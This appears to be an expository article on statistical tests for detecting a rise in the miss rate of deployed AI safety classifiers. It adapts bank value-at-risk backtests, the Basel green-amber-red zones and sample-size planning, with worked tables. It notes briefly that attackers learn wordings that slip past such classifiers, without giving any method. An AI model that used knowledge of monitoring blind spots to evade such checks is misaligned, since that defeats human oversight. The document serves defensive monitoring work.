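# Statistical tests for detecting drift in the failure rate of deployed AI classifiers

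## Background: classifiers, misses and tests of a rate

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Online platforms and AI companies use classifiers to screen posts, prompts and conversations for harmful material, such as threats or instructions for building weapons. Before deploying a classifier, the operator usually measures how often it lets harmful items through. That figure can go out of date, because users change how they write, attackers learn which wordings get past, and engineers alter the software around the classifier. Such changes are called drift, and the operator will later want to know whether they have raised the failure rate. A few extra failures may just be bad luck, so the operator can use statistical tests to calculate how often luck alone would produce a result at least as bad as the one observed. Several of these tests come from banking, where supervisors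 have used them since the 1990s to check banks' forecasts of their own trading losses.

### Scores, thresholds and the miss rate

Screening classifiers commonly produce a score and then a decision. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation service as returning a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. The service flags an item if its score is high enough to meet a threshold, which OpenAI does not publish. The operator decides what to do with a flagged item, and may block it, hide it or send it to a human reviewer. Here, "blocking" refers to any of these actions.

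A classifier's decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a harmful item that the classifier blocks, and a true negative is a harmless item that it passes. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks, and a miss, also called a false negative, is a harmful item that it passes. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, advises developers to adjust the threshold until the balance between the two kinds of error suits them. A measured miss rate therefore applies to one particular threshold, because raising the threshold raises the miss rate even when the model stays the same.

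The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes:

miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + true positives)

This fraction excludes harmless items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) defines the same quantity as the probability that an item is not flagged, given that it is harmful, and finds that overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Hu ran several language models as moderators on the same set of items, about half of them harmful. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Mistral-7B (79.5% against 74.5%) but missed more than twice the share of harmful items (26.1% against 10.2%).

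Accuracy misleads even more when harmful items are rare, as they are on most platforms. On a platform that handles a million items a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a classifier that blocks nothing is right 99.9% of the time. One with a 1% miss rate lets through 10 harmful items a day, or 0.001% of all traffic. If the number of harmful items doubles and the classifier stays the same, misses also double as a share of traffic, and an operator watching that share would wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse. The daily number of misses still matters to the people who receive the harmful items, but it depends on both how good the classifier is and how much harm people are sending. Dividing misses by the number of harmful items removes the effect of volume.

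A deployed system shows the same effect. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about developing nuclear weapons. On several hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones (a miss rate of 5.2%), flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In live traffic, where nuclear conversations are rare, a classifier with the same miss rate and no false positives would have an accuracy close to 100%.

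### The running example

Suppose an operator approves a classifier with a miss rate of 1%. This validated level, written p0, is the rate that testing established or the supplier promised at the time of approval. Some months later, the operator collects 250 harmful items from live traffic and counts how many the classifier missed. Each item needs a reliable label, which is hard to get. If the miss rate is still 1%, the expected count is 2.5.

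A 1% miss rate is demanding. Anthropic's figure is 5.2%, and in *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, about one in nine harmful English cases went unflagged. The example also treats 1% as exact, although a rate measured on a few hundred items would be uncertain. The example's two numbers come from bank regulation, which makes it easy to apply results from that field.

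Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only with a small stated probability. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the example of a bank that reports a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million, which means it expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Supervisors began to use VaR to set capital requirements, the cushion that a bank must hold against losses. According to the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the committee, a body of banking supervisors from the Group of Ten countries, put forward a standard formula in April 1993. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995 the committee proposed to allow it. But a model that understated the risk would also lower the capital that the bank had to hold. To address this, the committee adopted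 a backtest, which compares the model's stated failure rate with the failures that then occur. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, explain that the bank compares each day's VaR with the next day's trading result and counts every loss beyond VaR as an exception, the equivalent of a classifier's miss. A bank with too many exceptions in a year, about 250 trading days, must hold more capital. Supervisors can count these failures without understanding the model, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the current rulebook, still uses 250 days and a 1% VaR.

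### Testing whether the rate has risen

Suppose the operator finds 5 misses among the 250 items. That rate of 2% is twice the validated level, but the rate in a small sample can easily differ that much from the true rate. Even a count of zero leaves the true rate uncertain. In each of three categories of harm, the service in *SITO* flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases, yet a false-positive rate of 3.2% was still consistent with the data.

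A hypothesis test deals with this by fixing a rule in advance. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the operator keeps unless the data are strong evidence against it. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the miss rate is still 1%. Operators may prefer to accept a small rise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the model's running average risk never exceeds the nominal level by more than a tolerance the operator sets in advance. The running example sets this tolerance at zero. The rule is then a cutoff, say six misses, at or above which the test signals a rise.

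To see how good a cutoff is, one needs the probability of each possible count, and the binomial distribution supplies it. If each of n items has the same probability p of being a miss, and the items do not affect one another, then the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of k misses and n − k catches in one particular order, and C(n, k) is the number of possible orders. No misses can occur in only one order, 250 catches in a row, which has a probability of 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, at a 1% miss rate. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tabulates these probabilities for banks' exceptions, and the figures below are the same, with misses in place of exceptions.

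| Misses in 250 harmful items | True miss rate 1% | True miss rate 2% | True miss rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.1% | 38.4% | 76.3% |

The bottom row gives the two probabilities statisticians use to judge a test. A false alarm occurs when the test signals a rise that has not happened. With the cutoff at six, a classifier still at 1% has a 4.1% chance of causing one by producing six or more misses by luck. (Hu uses "false alarm" to mean a false positive, a harmless item that a model flags, which is an error of the classifier and not of the test that monitors it.) Power is the probability that the test signals when the miss rate has risen by a given amount, so it depends on the size of the rise. Here it is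 76.3% if the rate has tripled to 3%, but only 38.4% if it has doubled.

A count below the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the miss rate has not risen. If the rate had doubled, this test would fail to detect it more often than not. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, gave a similar warning about banking, where a test with low power will often classify an inaccurate model as acceptably accurate. Lowering the cutoff to five raises the power against a tripled rate to 87.2%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 10.8%. The operator would need more than 250 harmful items to improve both at once.

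The table can also be used to compare miss rates by their likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Each column lists the probabilities of the different counts at one miss rate, and these add up to 100%. Reading across a row instead gives the likelihood of each miss rate for one observed count. Likelihoods need not add up to anything, and one alone means little, so they are compared by taking the ratio of two. An online textbook chapter, *Likelihoods*, introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. The probability of this result is 0.044 for a fair coin and 0.302 for a coin that favours heads 80% of the time, so the result is nearly seven times as probable with the biased coin.

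For the 5 misses in 250, the likelihoods are 6.7% at a miss rate of 1%, 17.7% at 2% and 10.9% at 3%. Of all possible rates, 2% has the highest likelihood because it is the share observed. The data are about 2.7 times more probable if the rate has doubled from 1% to 2% than if it has stayed at 1%. How much more probable a doubling is than no change also depends on how plausible a doubling was before anyone saw the data. The ratio of 2.7 is weak evidence by the benchmark *Likelihoods* cites, under which 8 is moderately strong and 32 is strong.

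### Independence and stationarity

All of these numbers depend on the binomial formula, which multiplies the probabilities of separate items and uses the same p for every item. It is therefore correct only if the items are independent and p is constant.

Independence means that the outcome of one item does not help to predict the outcome of another. The Basle Committee called it the primary assumption behind counting exceptions. Campbell explains it through the hit sequence, which records outcomes in order, with 1 for each exception and 0 otherwise. If the exceptions are independent, earlier entries do not help to predict the next one. Classifiers can easily break this condition. Suppose the 250 harmful items are 25 prompts, each sent by an attacker in ten nearly identical copies, and the classifier treats all copies of a prompt alike. The expected number of misses is still 2.5, but each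 missed prompt produces ten misses. The chance of ten or more misses at an unchanged 1% rate is therefore 22%, compared with less than one in a thousand for independent items.

Stationarity means that the probabilities that generate the data do not change over time. A commuter who works out in June how often the train is late and relies on that figure in January is assuming stationarity. The Basle Committee, a group of bank supervisors, listed as one weakness of banks' models that "the past is not always a good approximation of the future". Anthropic found real conversations more complex and surprising than its synthetic test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Those errors were false positives, but a change in what people write can also change the miss rate.

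The miss rate can change even while the classifier stays the same, because it is an average over different kinds of harm. In *SITO*, for instance, the misses were not evenly spread. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of threats and 3% of frauds. If four in five harmful items are threats and the rest are frauds, the overall miss rate is 1%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the rate rises to 1.75%. Using harmful items as the denominator therefore protects the rate only from changes in the amount of harm, not from changes in the mix.

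A test for drift looks for a change in the miss rate between approval and a later check, but the binomial formula assumes stationarity, meaning that the rate stayed constant during the check itself. Suppose the check covers 250 items, and the miss rate is 1% for the first 125 and 5% for the rest. The expected number of misses is 7.5, the same as for a steady 3%. An operator who sees only the total would estimate the current rate at about 3% when it is already 5%.

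## How a bank's backtest translates to a classifier

A bank's backtest needs only two inputs: a promised failure rate and a record of which outcomes were failures. The size of each loss does not enter the calculation. An operator who has the same two inputs for a classifier can run the same calculation, with these substitutions:

| Bank | Classifier |
|---|---|
| Trading day | Harmful item with a trusted label |
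| Exception: a loss beyond VaR | Miss: a harmful item that the classifier passes |
| Stated probability of an exception, 1% | Validated level p0, 1% in the running example |
| Hit sequence: 1 for an exception, 0 for any other day | Record in order of arrival: 1 for a miss, 0 for a catch |
| About 250 trading days, or one year | 250 harmful items, however long they take to arrive |

A bank's record grows by one entry each trading day, but a classifier's grows at a rate that depends on how often harmful items arrive. A platform that receives 1,000 harmful items a day collects 250 in six hours, while a service that screens for a rare harm may need years to collect as many. Items from a single afternoon are more likely to come from a few senders, so they are less likely to be independent.

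Banks and operators may care about different directions of error. Campbell notes that too few exceptions suggest a bank's VaR is overly conservative. The test that the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995 therefore checks for departures in either direction. Its null hypothesis, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), is that the exception rate equals the promised rate. The Basel Committee's count checks only for too many exceptions, and an operator worried about drift usually wants the same check.

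A bank's accounts show the result of every trading day, but an operator learns of a miss only if someone labels an item that the classifier has passed, and most such items go unlabelled. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that people mainly monitor a model's performance by comparing its predictions with true labels, which requires having those labels. For now, we assume that the operator has them.

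### A daily forecast and a frozen classifier

A bank makes a new VaR forecast every day. Campbell defines VaR as a quantile of the profit-and-loss distribution given current information, including market conditions and what the bank holds. Suppose the daily result follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $4.3 million. The 1% VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations, or $10 million. If markets become more volatile and the standard deviation doubles, a correct model raises VaR to $20 million, and the chance of an exception stays at 1%. If the bank left VaR at $10 million, the chance would rise to about 12%.

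The daily update also makes the exceptions independent. Past exceptions are part of what the bank knows, so if tomorrow's chance is 1% given everything known today, it is the same after a month without exceptions as after three in a row. The probability of exceptions on two particular days is then 0.01 × 0.01, and so on for any number of days. A correct VaR model therefore meets both conditions of the binomial formula even while markets change. Campbell credits the economist Peter Christoffersen with showing, in 1998, that checking a VaR model means checking these two properties of the hit sequence.

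A frozen classifier, one whose model and threshold haven't changed since approval, is more like the bank that left VaR at $10 million. Its 1% miss rate is an average over one set of test traffic, in which some items were easier to catch than others. The classifier in the earlier example misses 0.5% of threats and 3% of frauds, with four threats for every fraud. If new items keep arriving at random from that mix, each item of unknown category has a 1% chance of being missed, and the binomial formula holds. But if all 250 harmful items in one week are frauds, a test with a cutoff of six misses has a 76.3% chance of signaling, even though the classifier is as good at catching fraud as it was at approval.

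Too many exceptions are evidence against a bank's model, because a correct model would have adjusted to the market. When a classifier misses too many cases, that is evidence that it is doing worse on current traffic than on the test traffic, but the cause may be either the classifier or the traffic. The closest counterpart of a daily VaR would be a threshold that the operator resets as traffic changes, lowering it enough during a wave of fraud to keep the expected miss rate at 1%.

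*Backtesting Lambda Value at Risk* (2016) examines a variant of VaR whose exceptions do not all have the same probability, and concludes that Kupiec's test cannot be applied to it directly.

### Average and conditional validity

A stated failure rate is valid on average if it is correct over all cases combined. It is conditionally valid if it is also correct within each group or situation that an evaluator can identify in advance. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, sort backtests by the information they condition on. Kupiec's test and the Basel Committee's count use no such information, so they check only the average. Christoffersen's test also conditions on whether there was an exception the previous day, and later tests condition on the last four days or on the forecast itself.

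Real bank models can fall well short of the correct model described above. Dimitriadis and Puke compared three VaR models on US stock-index futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. The crudest, historical simulation, uses the 1% quantile of the past 250 trading days as its forecast and responds slowly to a crisis. It had the worst forecasting score of the three, yet it was the only one that a standard calibration test did not reject. They warn that regulation based on such tests may favour slow models over better ones. This section therefore contrasts a *correct* VaR model with a healthy classifier, and many banks' models are somewhere in between.

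Average figures can hide large errors in AI evaluation too. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) constructed ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores of 50 AI agents. The ranges contained 80.4% of scores across all agents, but only 64.6% for the 15 most volatile agents. Calibrating the volatile agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4%. Averages over time can also hide errors. In *Conformal Kelly* (2026), an investment experiment, forecast ranges came close to their target coverage overall, but they fell sixteen percentage points short in 2022 and higher coverage later made up the difference.

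Mathematical guarantees can have the same limit. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) gives a method for capping a language model's expected rate of failures, such as safety violations. The cap holds on average, and only if the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the combined data would not change its probability. The data stop being exchangeable when a new kind of attack suddenly becomes common.

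### What "the miss rate has risen" can mean

An operator has to decide what counts as a rise before choosing a test. The main options appear in Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, who designed a test that an operator can consult continuously. They write their hypotheses for any risk, meaning the average of some chosen loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and only harmful items count, the risk is the miss rate. Let p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that the classifier misses the first harmful item, the second and so on, and let ε be the tolerance. Three possible null hypotheses are:

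- **Constant rate, absolute tolerance:** every item has the same miss probability p, and p ≤ p0 + ε.
- **Running average, absolute tolerance:** (p1 + … + pt) ÷ t ≤ p0 + ε after every item t.
- **Constant rate, relative tolerance:** every item has the same miss probability p, and p ≤ (1 + ε) × p0.

Setting ε to zero gives the version without tolerance, under which any rise counts, however small.

The running average allows the rate to drift, but it is slow to reflect a recent change. Suppose the miss rate is 1% for the first 1,000 harmful items and then triples to 3%, and the operator tolerates a rise of half a percentage point. The running average does not pass 1.5% until another 334 harmful items have arrived. Until then the null hypothesis is true, and the test is correct not to reject it. An operator who cares about the current rate should instead test whether pt itself exceeds p0 + ε.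 A single item is not enough to estimate a probability, so in practice the test uses the average over a recent window, such as the last 250 harmful items. A shorter window reflects a change sooner but gives the test less power.

The choice between absolute and relative tolerance matters most when validated miss rates differ between categories. An absolute tolerance of half a percentage point would let the miss rate for threats double from 0.5% to 1%, but the rate for fraud could rise only from 3% to 3.5%. A relative tolerance of 50% would set the limits at 0.75% for threats and 4.5% for fraud.

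The operator must also state whether p0 is a promised failure rate or a measured one. If a supplier promised 1%, the operator can test against that number directly. But a measured 1% is an estimate. If it came from 10 misses in 1,000 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a later rate of 1.5% might not mean that the failure rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this uncertainty by comparing new data with an upper bound on the original risk.

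### Harmful and benign shifts

Traffic can change without making the classifier worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it leaves the chosen risk within the tolerance, and harmful if it pushes the risk above that tolerance. In one of their illustrations, two classes form well-separated clouds of points, and the first class's share falls from 70% to 30%. A model that could tell the clouds apart still can. In another, the points start out spread evenly over a square, and a point's class depends, apart from a little noise, on whether it lies within a quarter-circle around one corner. The new points are denser near that corner, but the boundary doesn't move, so a model that had learned it still works.

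They then move the two clouds close enough to overlap. The classifier is the best possible one for traffic in which a quarter of the points belong to the second class. Their formula gives it an overall error rate of 12.7% on that traffic and 26.0% once the second class makes up three quarters. The increase exceeds their tolerance of five percentage points, so the shift counts as harmful. But the classifier gets 32.6% of second-class points wrong both before and after the shift, so if the second class stands for harmful items, the miss rate has not changed. Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends on which risk the operator monitors.

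How severe a change looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it blurred, shifted and scribbled-over versions. Only shifting the digits sideways, arguably the mildest change to a human eye, consistently harmed its performance. The test they tried for detecting any change at all had a related weakness, since it behaved much the same under slow benign drift as under slow harmful drift.

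People who act on a classifier's output can also change its measured error rate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a frozen medical classifier whose predictions, after a certain point, influenced clinicians' treatment decisions more. A monitor that tracked the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms, because treatment affects the outcomes that the predictions are compared with.

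### A change in the mix of harms

In the example of threats and frauds, the overall miss rate rises from the validated 1% to 1.75% when frauds grow from one fifth to half of the harmful items, even though the miss rate in each category stays the same. This raises the chance of six or more misses in 250 items from 4.1% to 27.5%. A signal would correctly indicate that the overall rate had risen, but an engineer who looked for a fault in the classifier would find none.

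A change in the mix can also hide a fault. Suppose frauds fall to one tenth of harmful items while the classifier's miss rate for them rises from 3% to 5.5%. The overall rate is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5%, which is still 1%. A test of the overall rate is no more likely to signal than before, although the classifier now misses nearly twice the share of frauds.

Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, describes both patterns in credit ratings. In some rating systems, a grade always carries the same probability of default, so a recession only moves borrowers into worse grades. In others, a grade's probability of default changes with the economy. Tasche notes that the Basel II rules require banks to compare forecast and actual default rates for each grade separately. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) does this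 with an exact binomial test per grade. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) monitored an image classifier in a similar way, using a separate baseline error rate for each of ten categories.

Testing each category separately leaves much less data for each test. Of 250 harmful items in the original mix, for example, only about 50 are frauds. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 4.1%, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. An operator can avoid running many tests by weighting the current category rates by the original mix, which removes the effect of a changing mix, but the weighted average may hide a fault in a small category.

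### How far the transfer has gone

Nobody appears to have published a use of Kupiec's or Christoffersen's test on an AI classifier's misses, so the correspondence in the table is a proposal by analogy.

Credit scoring is the closest parallel. Tasche treats it as binary classification, with a score that separates future defaulters from other borrowers, and *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) applied a one-sided binomial test and a traffic-light scheme to a machine-learning model. But these tests use the share of borrowers in a grade who defaulted, whereas a miss rate would correspond to the share of all defaulters whom the model had rated as safe. In *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, Tasche considers the binomial test unreliable even for credit, because defaults are correlated.

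Work on AI has so far borrowed ideas from banking that are more general than the backtest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines which of banks' methods for managing model risk suit AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, judge that ongoing monitoring transfers only in part. Bank models mostly face economic conditions, which do not respond to the model and are fairly stable for long stretches. The main threat to an AI agent is an adversary who studies its controls and changes tactics, so past failure rates predict future ones less reliably.

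## Counting misses: the exact binomial test and the three-zone scheme

The false alarm rates in the running example came from adding up binomial probabilities, and the same sum works for any sample size and any validated level. Write n for the number of labelled harmful items, x for the misses observed, and X for the number that an unchanged classifier produces by chance. The probability of at least x misses has one term for each count from x up to n:

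P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, k) × p0^k × (1 − p0)^(n − k), for k = x, x + 1, …, n

This sum is the p-value of the one-sided exact binomial test, which signals if the p-value is no higher than a limit chosen beforehand, usually 5%. It is quicker to add up the few terms below x and subtract the total from 100%. In the running example, the probabilities of zero to four misses add up to 89.2%, so five misses have a p-value of 10.8%, and the cutoff for a 5% test is six.

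The null hypothesis is normally that the miss rate is *at most* p0, but the formula only needs p0 itself, because the chance of x or more misses grows with the rate, and any lower rate would cause fewer false alarms. The exact test therefore never exceeds its chosen false alarm rate, as Krishnamoorthy and Peng point out in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*. The actual rate is often well below the chosen one, because misses come in whole numbers. The operator in the running example can have a false alarm rate of 4.1% or 10.8%, but nothing in between.

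### Why the Committee rejected a single cutoff

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists both kinds of error for every cutoff up to 15. Some of its figures are below, again with "misses" in place of "exceptions".

| Signal at this many misses in 250 | False alarm (rate still 1%) | Rise undetected (rate now 2%) | Rise undetected (rate now 3%) | Rise undetected (rate now 5%) |
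|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 6 or more | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cutoff of five accepts a model with a true failure rate of 3% in 12.8% of cases and rejects one accurate model in nine. Moving the cutoff to seven nearly eliminates false alarms but increases the chance of accepting the 3% model to 37.5%. No cutoff in the table keeps both error rates low, which is the Basel Committee's stated reason for rejecting any scheme with only one threshold.

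More data would ease the conflict. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a second year of data raises the chance of detecting a tripled exception rate from 65% to roughly 90%. (Kupiec's two-sided test needs more exceptions to reject than a cutoff of five or six does.) But supervisors would wait longer for each verdict.

### Green, amber and red

The Committee solved this with two boundaries. Amber begins at the lowest count for which the probability of that many exceptions or fewer, if the true exception rate is still 1%, reaches 95%. Red begins where that probability reaches 99.99%. For 250 observations, the probability is 89.22% for four or fewer and 95.88% for five or fewer, so amber begins at five. It is 99.97% for nine or fewer and 99.99% for ten or fewer, so red begins at ten. The green zone is zero to four.

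An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of landing in amber or red, rather than the 5% that the 95% might suggest. The 95% threshold is based on the probability of five or fewer misses, while the false alarm rate is the probability of five or more, so both include exactly five. The conventional 5% test starts at six misses. For any sample size, its cutoff is one above the start of the amber zone.

Within the amber zone, the evidence that the failure rate has risen gets much stronger as misses increase. Exactly five misses are only 2.7 times as likely under a doubled rate as under an unchanged one, but exactly nine are about 44 times as likely. Similarly, in 1996 the Basle Committee made a bank's capital requirement rise step by step through this zone. It wanted supervisors to presume almost automatically that a model was faulty, but only in the red zone.

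A green result is weaker evidence of a stable miss rate than the Basel Committee suggests. The Committee sees "little reason for concern" in up to four exceptions, and says that accepting such results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is true if the rate has risen to 5%, but a classifier whose miss rate has doubled lands in the green zone 43.9% of the time. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating the absence of a signal as uninformative when the power against the smallest change that matters in practice is below 80%. By that rule, a green result on 250 items is informative about a tripling of the miss rate, where the power is 87.2%, but not about a doubling, where it is 56.1%.

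Another way to judge a green result is to check which miss rates it rules out. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the miss rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For four misses in 250 items, it is about 3.6%. Even with no misses in 250, the bound is 1.2%, which is too high to establish that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 items without a miss, according to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

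An operator can also calculate in advance how likely a reassuring result is. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the fact that the upper bound falls at or below a target exactly when the binomial probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer, calculated at the target rate, is 5% or less. To show that the miss rate has not reached 2%, for example, an operator with 250 items can see at most one miss, because at a 2% miss rate the probability of one or fewer is 3.9%, while the probability of two or fewer is 12.2%. If the classifier's miss rate is still 1%, only 28.6% of samples will have one miss or fewer. With 250 items, the operator will therefore usually be unable to show that the miss rate has not doubled, even when it has not changed.

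### Zones for other samples and validated levels

Recalculating the binomial probabilities extends the Committee's rule to other sample sizes and to rates other than 1%. *Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk* (2026) recomputes the zones for a record of 20 quarters, and *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) applies the same two percentages to a test that counts losses beyond several levels at once. The next table extends the rule to classifiers with three validated levels. Its last three columns give the probability of landing in amber or red, assuming that misses are independent.

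| Validated level | Labelled harmful items | Green | Amber | Red | Rate unchanged | Rate doubled | Rate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 | 0 | 1–3 | 4 or more | 22.1% | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more | 8.0% | 32.3% | 57.7% |
| 1% | 250 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0–14 | 15–23 | 24 or more | 8.2% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
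| 5% | 250 | 0–17 | 18–26 | 27 or more | 7.9% | 94.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0–61 | 62–76 | 77 or more | 5.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a validated level of 1%, increasing the number of items from 250 to 1,000 raises the chance of detecting a doubled failure rate from 56.1% to 89.7%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The red zone also becomes useful, because a tripled rate reaches it 88.9% of the time with 1,000 items, compared with 22.1% with 250.

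At a miss rate of 5%, close to what Anthropic measured for its nuclear classifier, 250 items are enough to detect most doublings. At 0.1%, the scheme barely works. With 250 items, the green zone covers only a count of zero, so a single miss triggers amber. An unchanged classifier leaves the green zone more than a fifth of the time, and one whose miss rate has doubled leaves it only 39.4% of the time. Holding false alarms to 5% means waiting for a second miss, which reduces the power against a doubling to 9.0%. Even with 1,000 items, the test at the 5% level has a power of only 14.3% against a doubling and 35.3% against a tripling.

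### How many items a check needs

The operator can choose which rise in the failure rate the test should detect and solve for n, instead of taking whatever sample is available. Medical researchers do this when they compare a new treatment's success rate in a single group of patients with a fixed benchmark. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) gives the smallest samples, with their cutoffs, for many pairs of rates. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from 5% with 80% power and a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires 169 cases and a cutoff of 14. The other two rows below come from the same calculation for lower validated rates.

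| Validated level | Doubled rate | Labelled harmful items needed | Signal at | Expected misses if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 169 | 14 or more | 8.5 |
| 1% | 2% | 905 | 15 or more | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,061 | 15 or more | 9.1 |

The last column hardly changes, and a rough calculation shows why. Let m be the expected number of misses at the validated level, which is n × p0. When misses are rare, the count varies around m with a standard deviation of about √m. A 5% test needs a cutoff about 1.64 standard deviations above m. After a doubling, the count varies around 2m with a standard deviation of √(2m), and for 80% power the cutoff has to be at least 0.84 of those below 2m. Both conditions hold if

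m ≥ 1.64 × √m + 0.84 × √(2m)

Dividing by √m gives √m ≥ 2.83, so m must be at least 8, whatever the validated level. An operator needs a sample large enough to contain about eight or nine misses when the classifier is performing at that level. The lower the level, the more harmful items the sample needs.

The rough calculation replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve, which makes the required samples about 12% too small here. This substitution has misled researchers before. A'Hern describes a standard formula of this kind that gives a sample size of 34 patients for distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 5% one with 90% power, but the exact power is 84% even with the best cutoff.

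Small rises take many more items to detect than large ones. At a validated level of 1%, detecting a tripling takes about 300 items, and detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 3,000. The test also needs more items if the validated level is an estimate rather than a fixed promise. Kaur finds that comparing two models with harm rates of 0.5% and 1% requires about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. Testing for the same doubling against a fixed promise of 0.5% would take about 1,800 items, so an operator who also has to measure the baseline needs roughly four times as many in total.

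Adding items can reduce the power slightly. With 905 items the cutoff is 15, but with 940 it has to rise to 16 to keep false alarms within 5%, and the power against a doubling drops from 80% to about 77%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng accept this and search upwards for the first sample size that reaches the target. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, audit resellers of access to language models to see whether some requests secretly go to a cheaper model. Their test compares the number of suspicious responses with the same kind of binomial cutoff, but they choose a sample size beyond which the power never falls below the target again. For a doubling from 1%, that is about 1,015 items. This is safer for an operator who cannot control exactly how many items will arrive.

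All these sample sizes assume a single planned check, and repeating the test every week would produce more false alarms. The operator can still stop early if the number of misses reaches the cutoff, as A'Hern points out for medical trials. If the plan is 905 items with a cutoff of 15, and the fifteenth miss comes at item 600, the remaining 305 items cannot lower the count, so the test can signal at once without raising its false alarm rate.

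### Very low validated levels

An operator who collects 250 labelled harmful items a year would need about eight months to gather the 169 items for a validated level of 5%. The 905 items for 1% would take 3.6 years, and the 9,061 for 0.1% would take 36 years. The classifier and the traffic would have changed many times in 36 years, so the test would be pointless by then.

Bank supervisors faced the same problem when they decided how much capital to require. Hendricks and Hirtle explain that supervisors could have based the requirement on a far more extreme loss, such as the 99.999th percentile, instead of multiplying an ordinary VaR by a safety factor. But a one-day loss at that percentile should occur only about once in 400 years of trading, which leaves too few observations to verify a model.

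Pre-release tests of AI models have this problem too. Kaur examined eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are big enough for a clean result to count against a harm rate of 1%, but none is big enough for 0.1%, which takes 2,995 items. Kaur also calculates that for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts would not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur concludes that for categories of harm this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

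Counting misses can hardly detect a small proportional rise, such as from one miss in a thousand to two. A larger rise, such as from 0.1% to 1%, is easy to catch, since about 300 items and a cutoff of two misses give 80% power. A modest sample is therefore enough if the operator only needs to know that the rate is still well under 1%.

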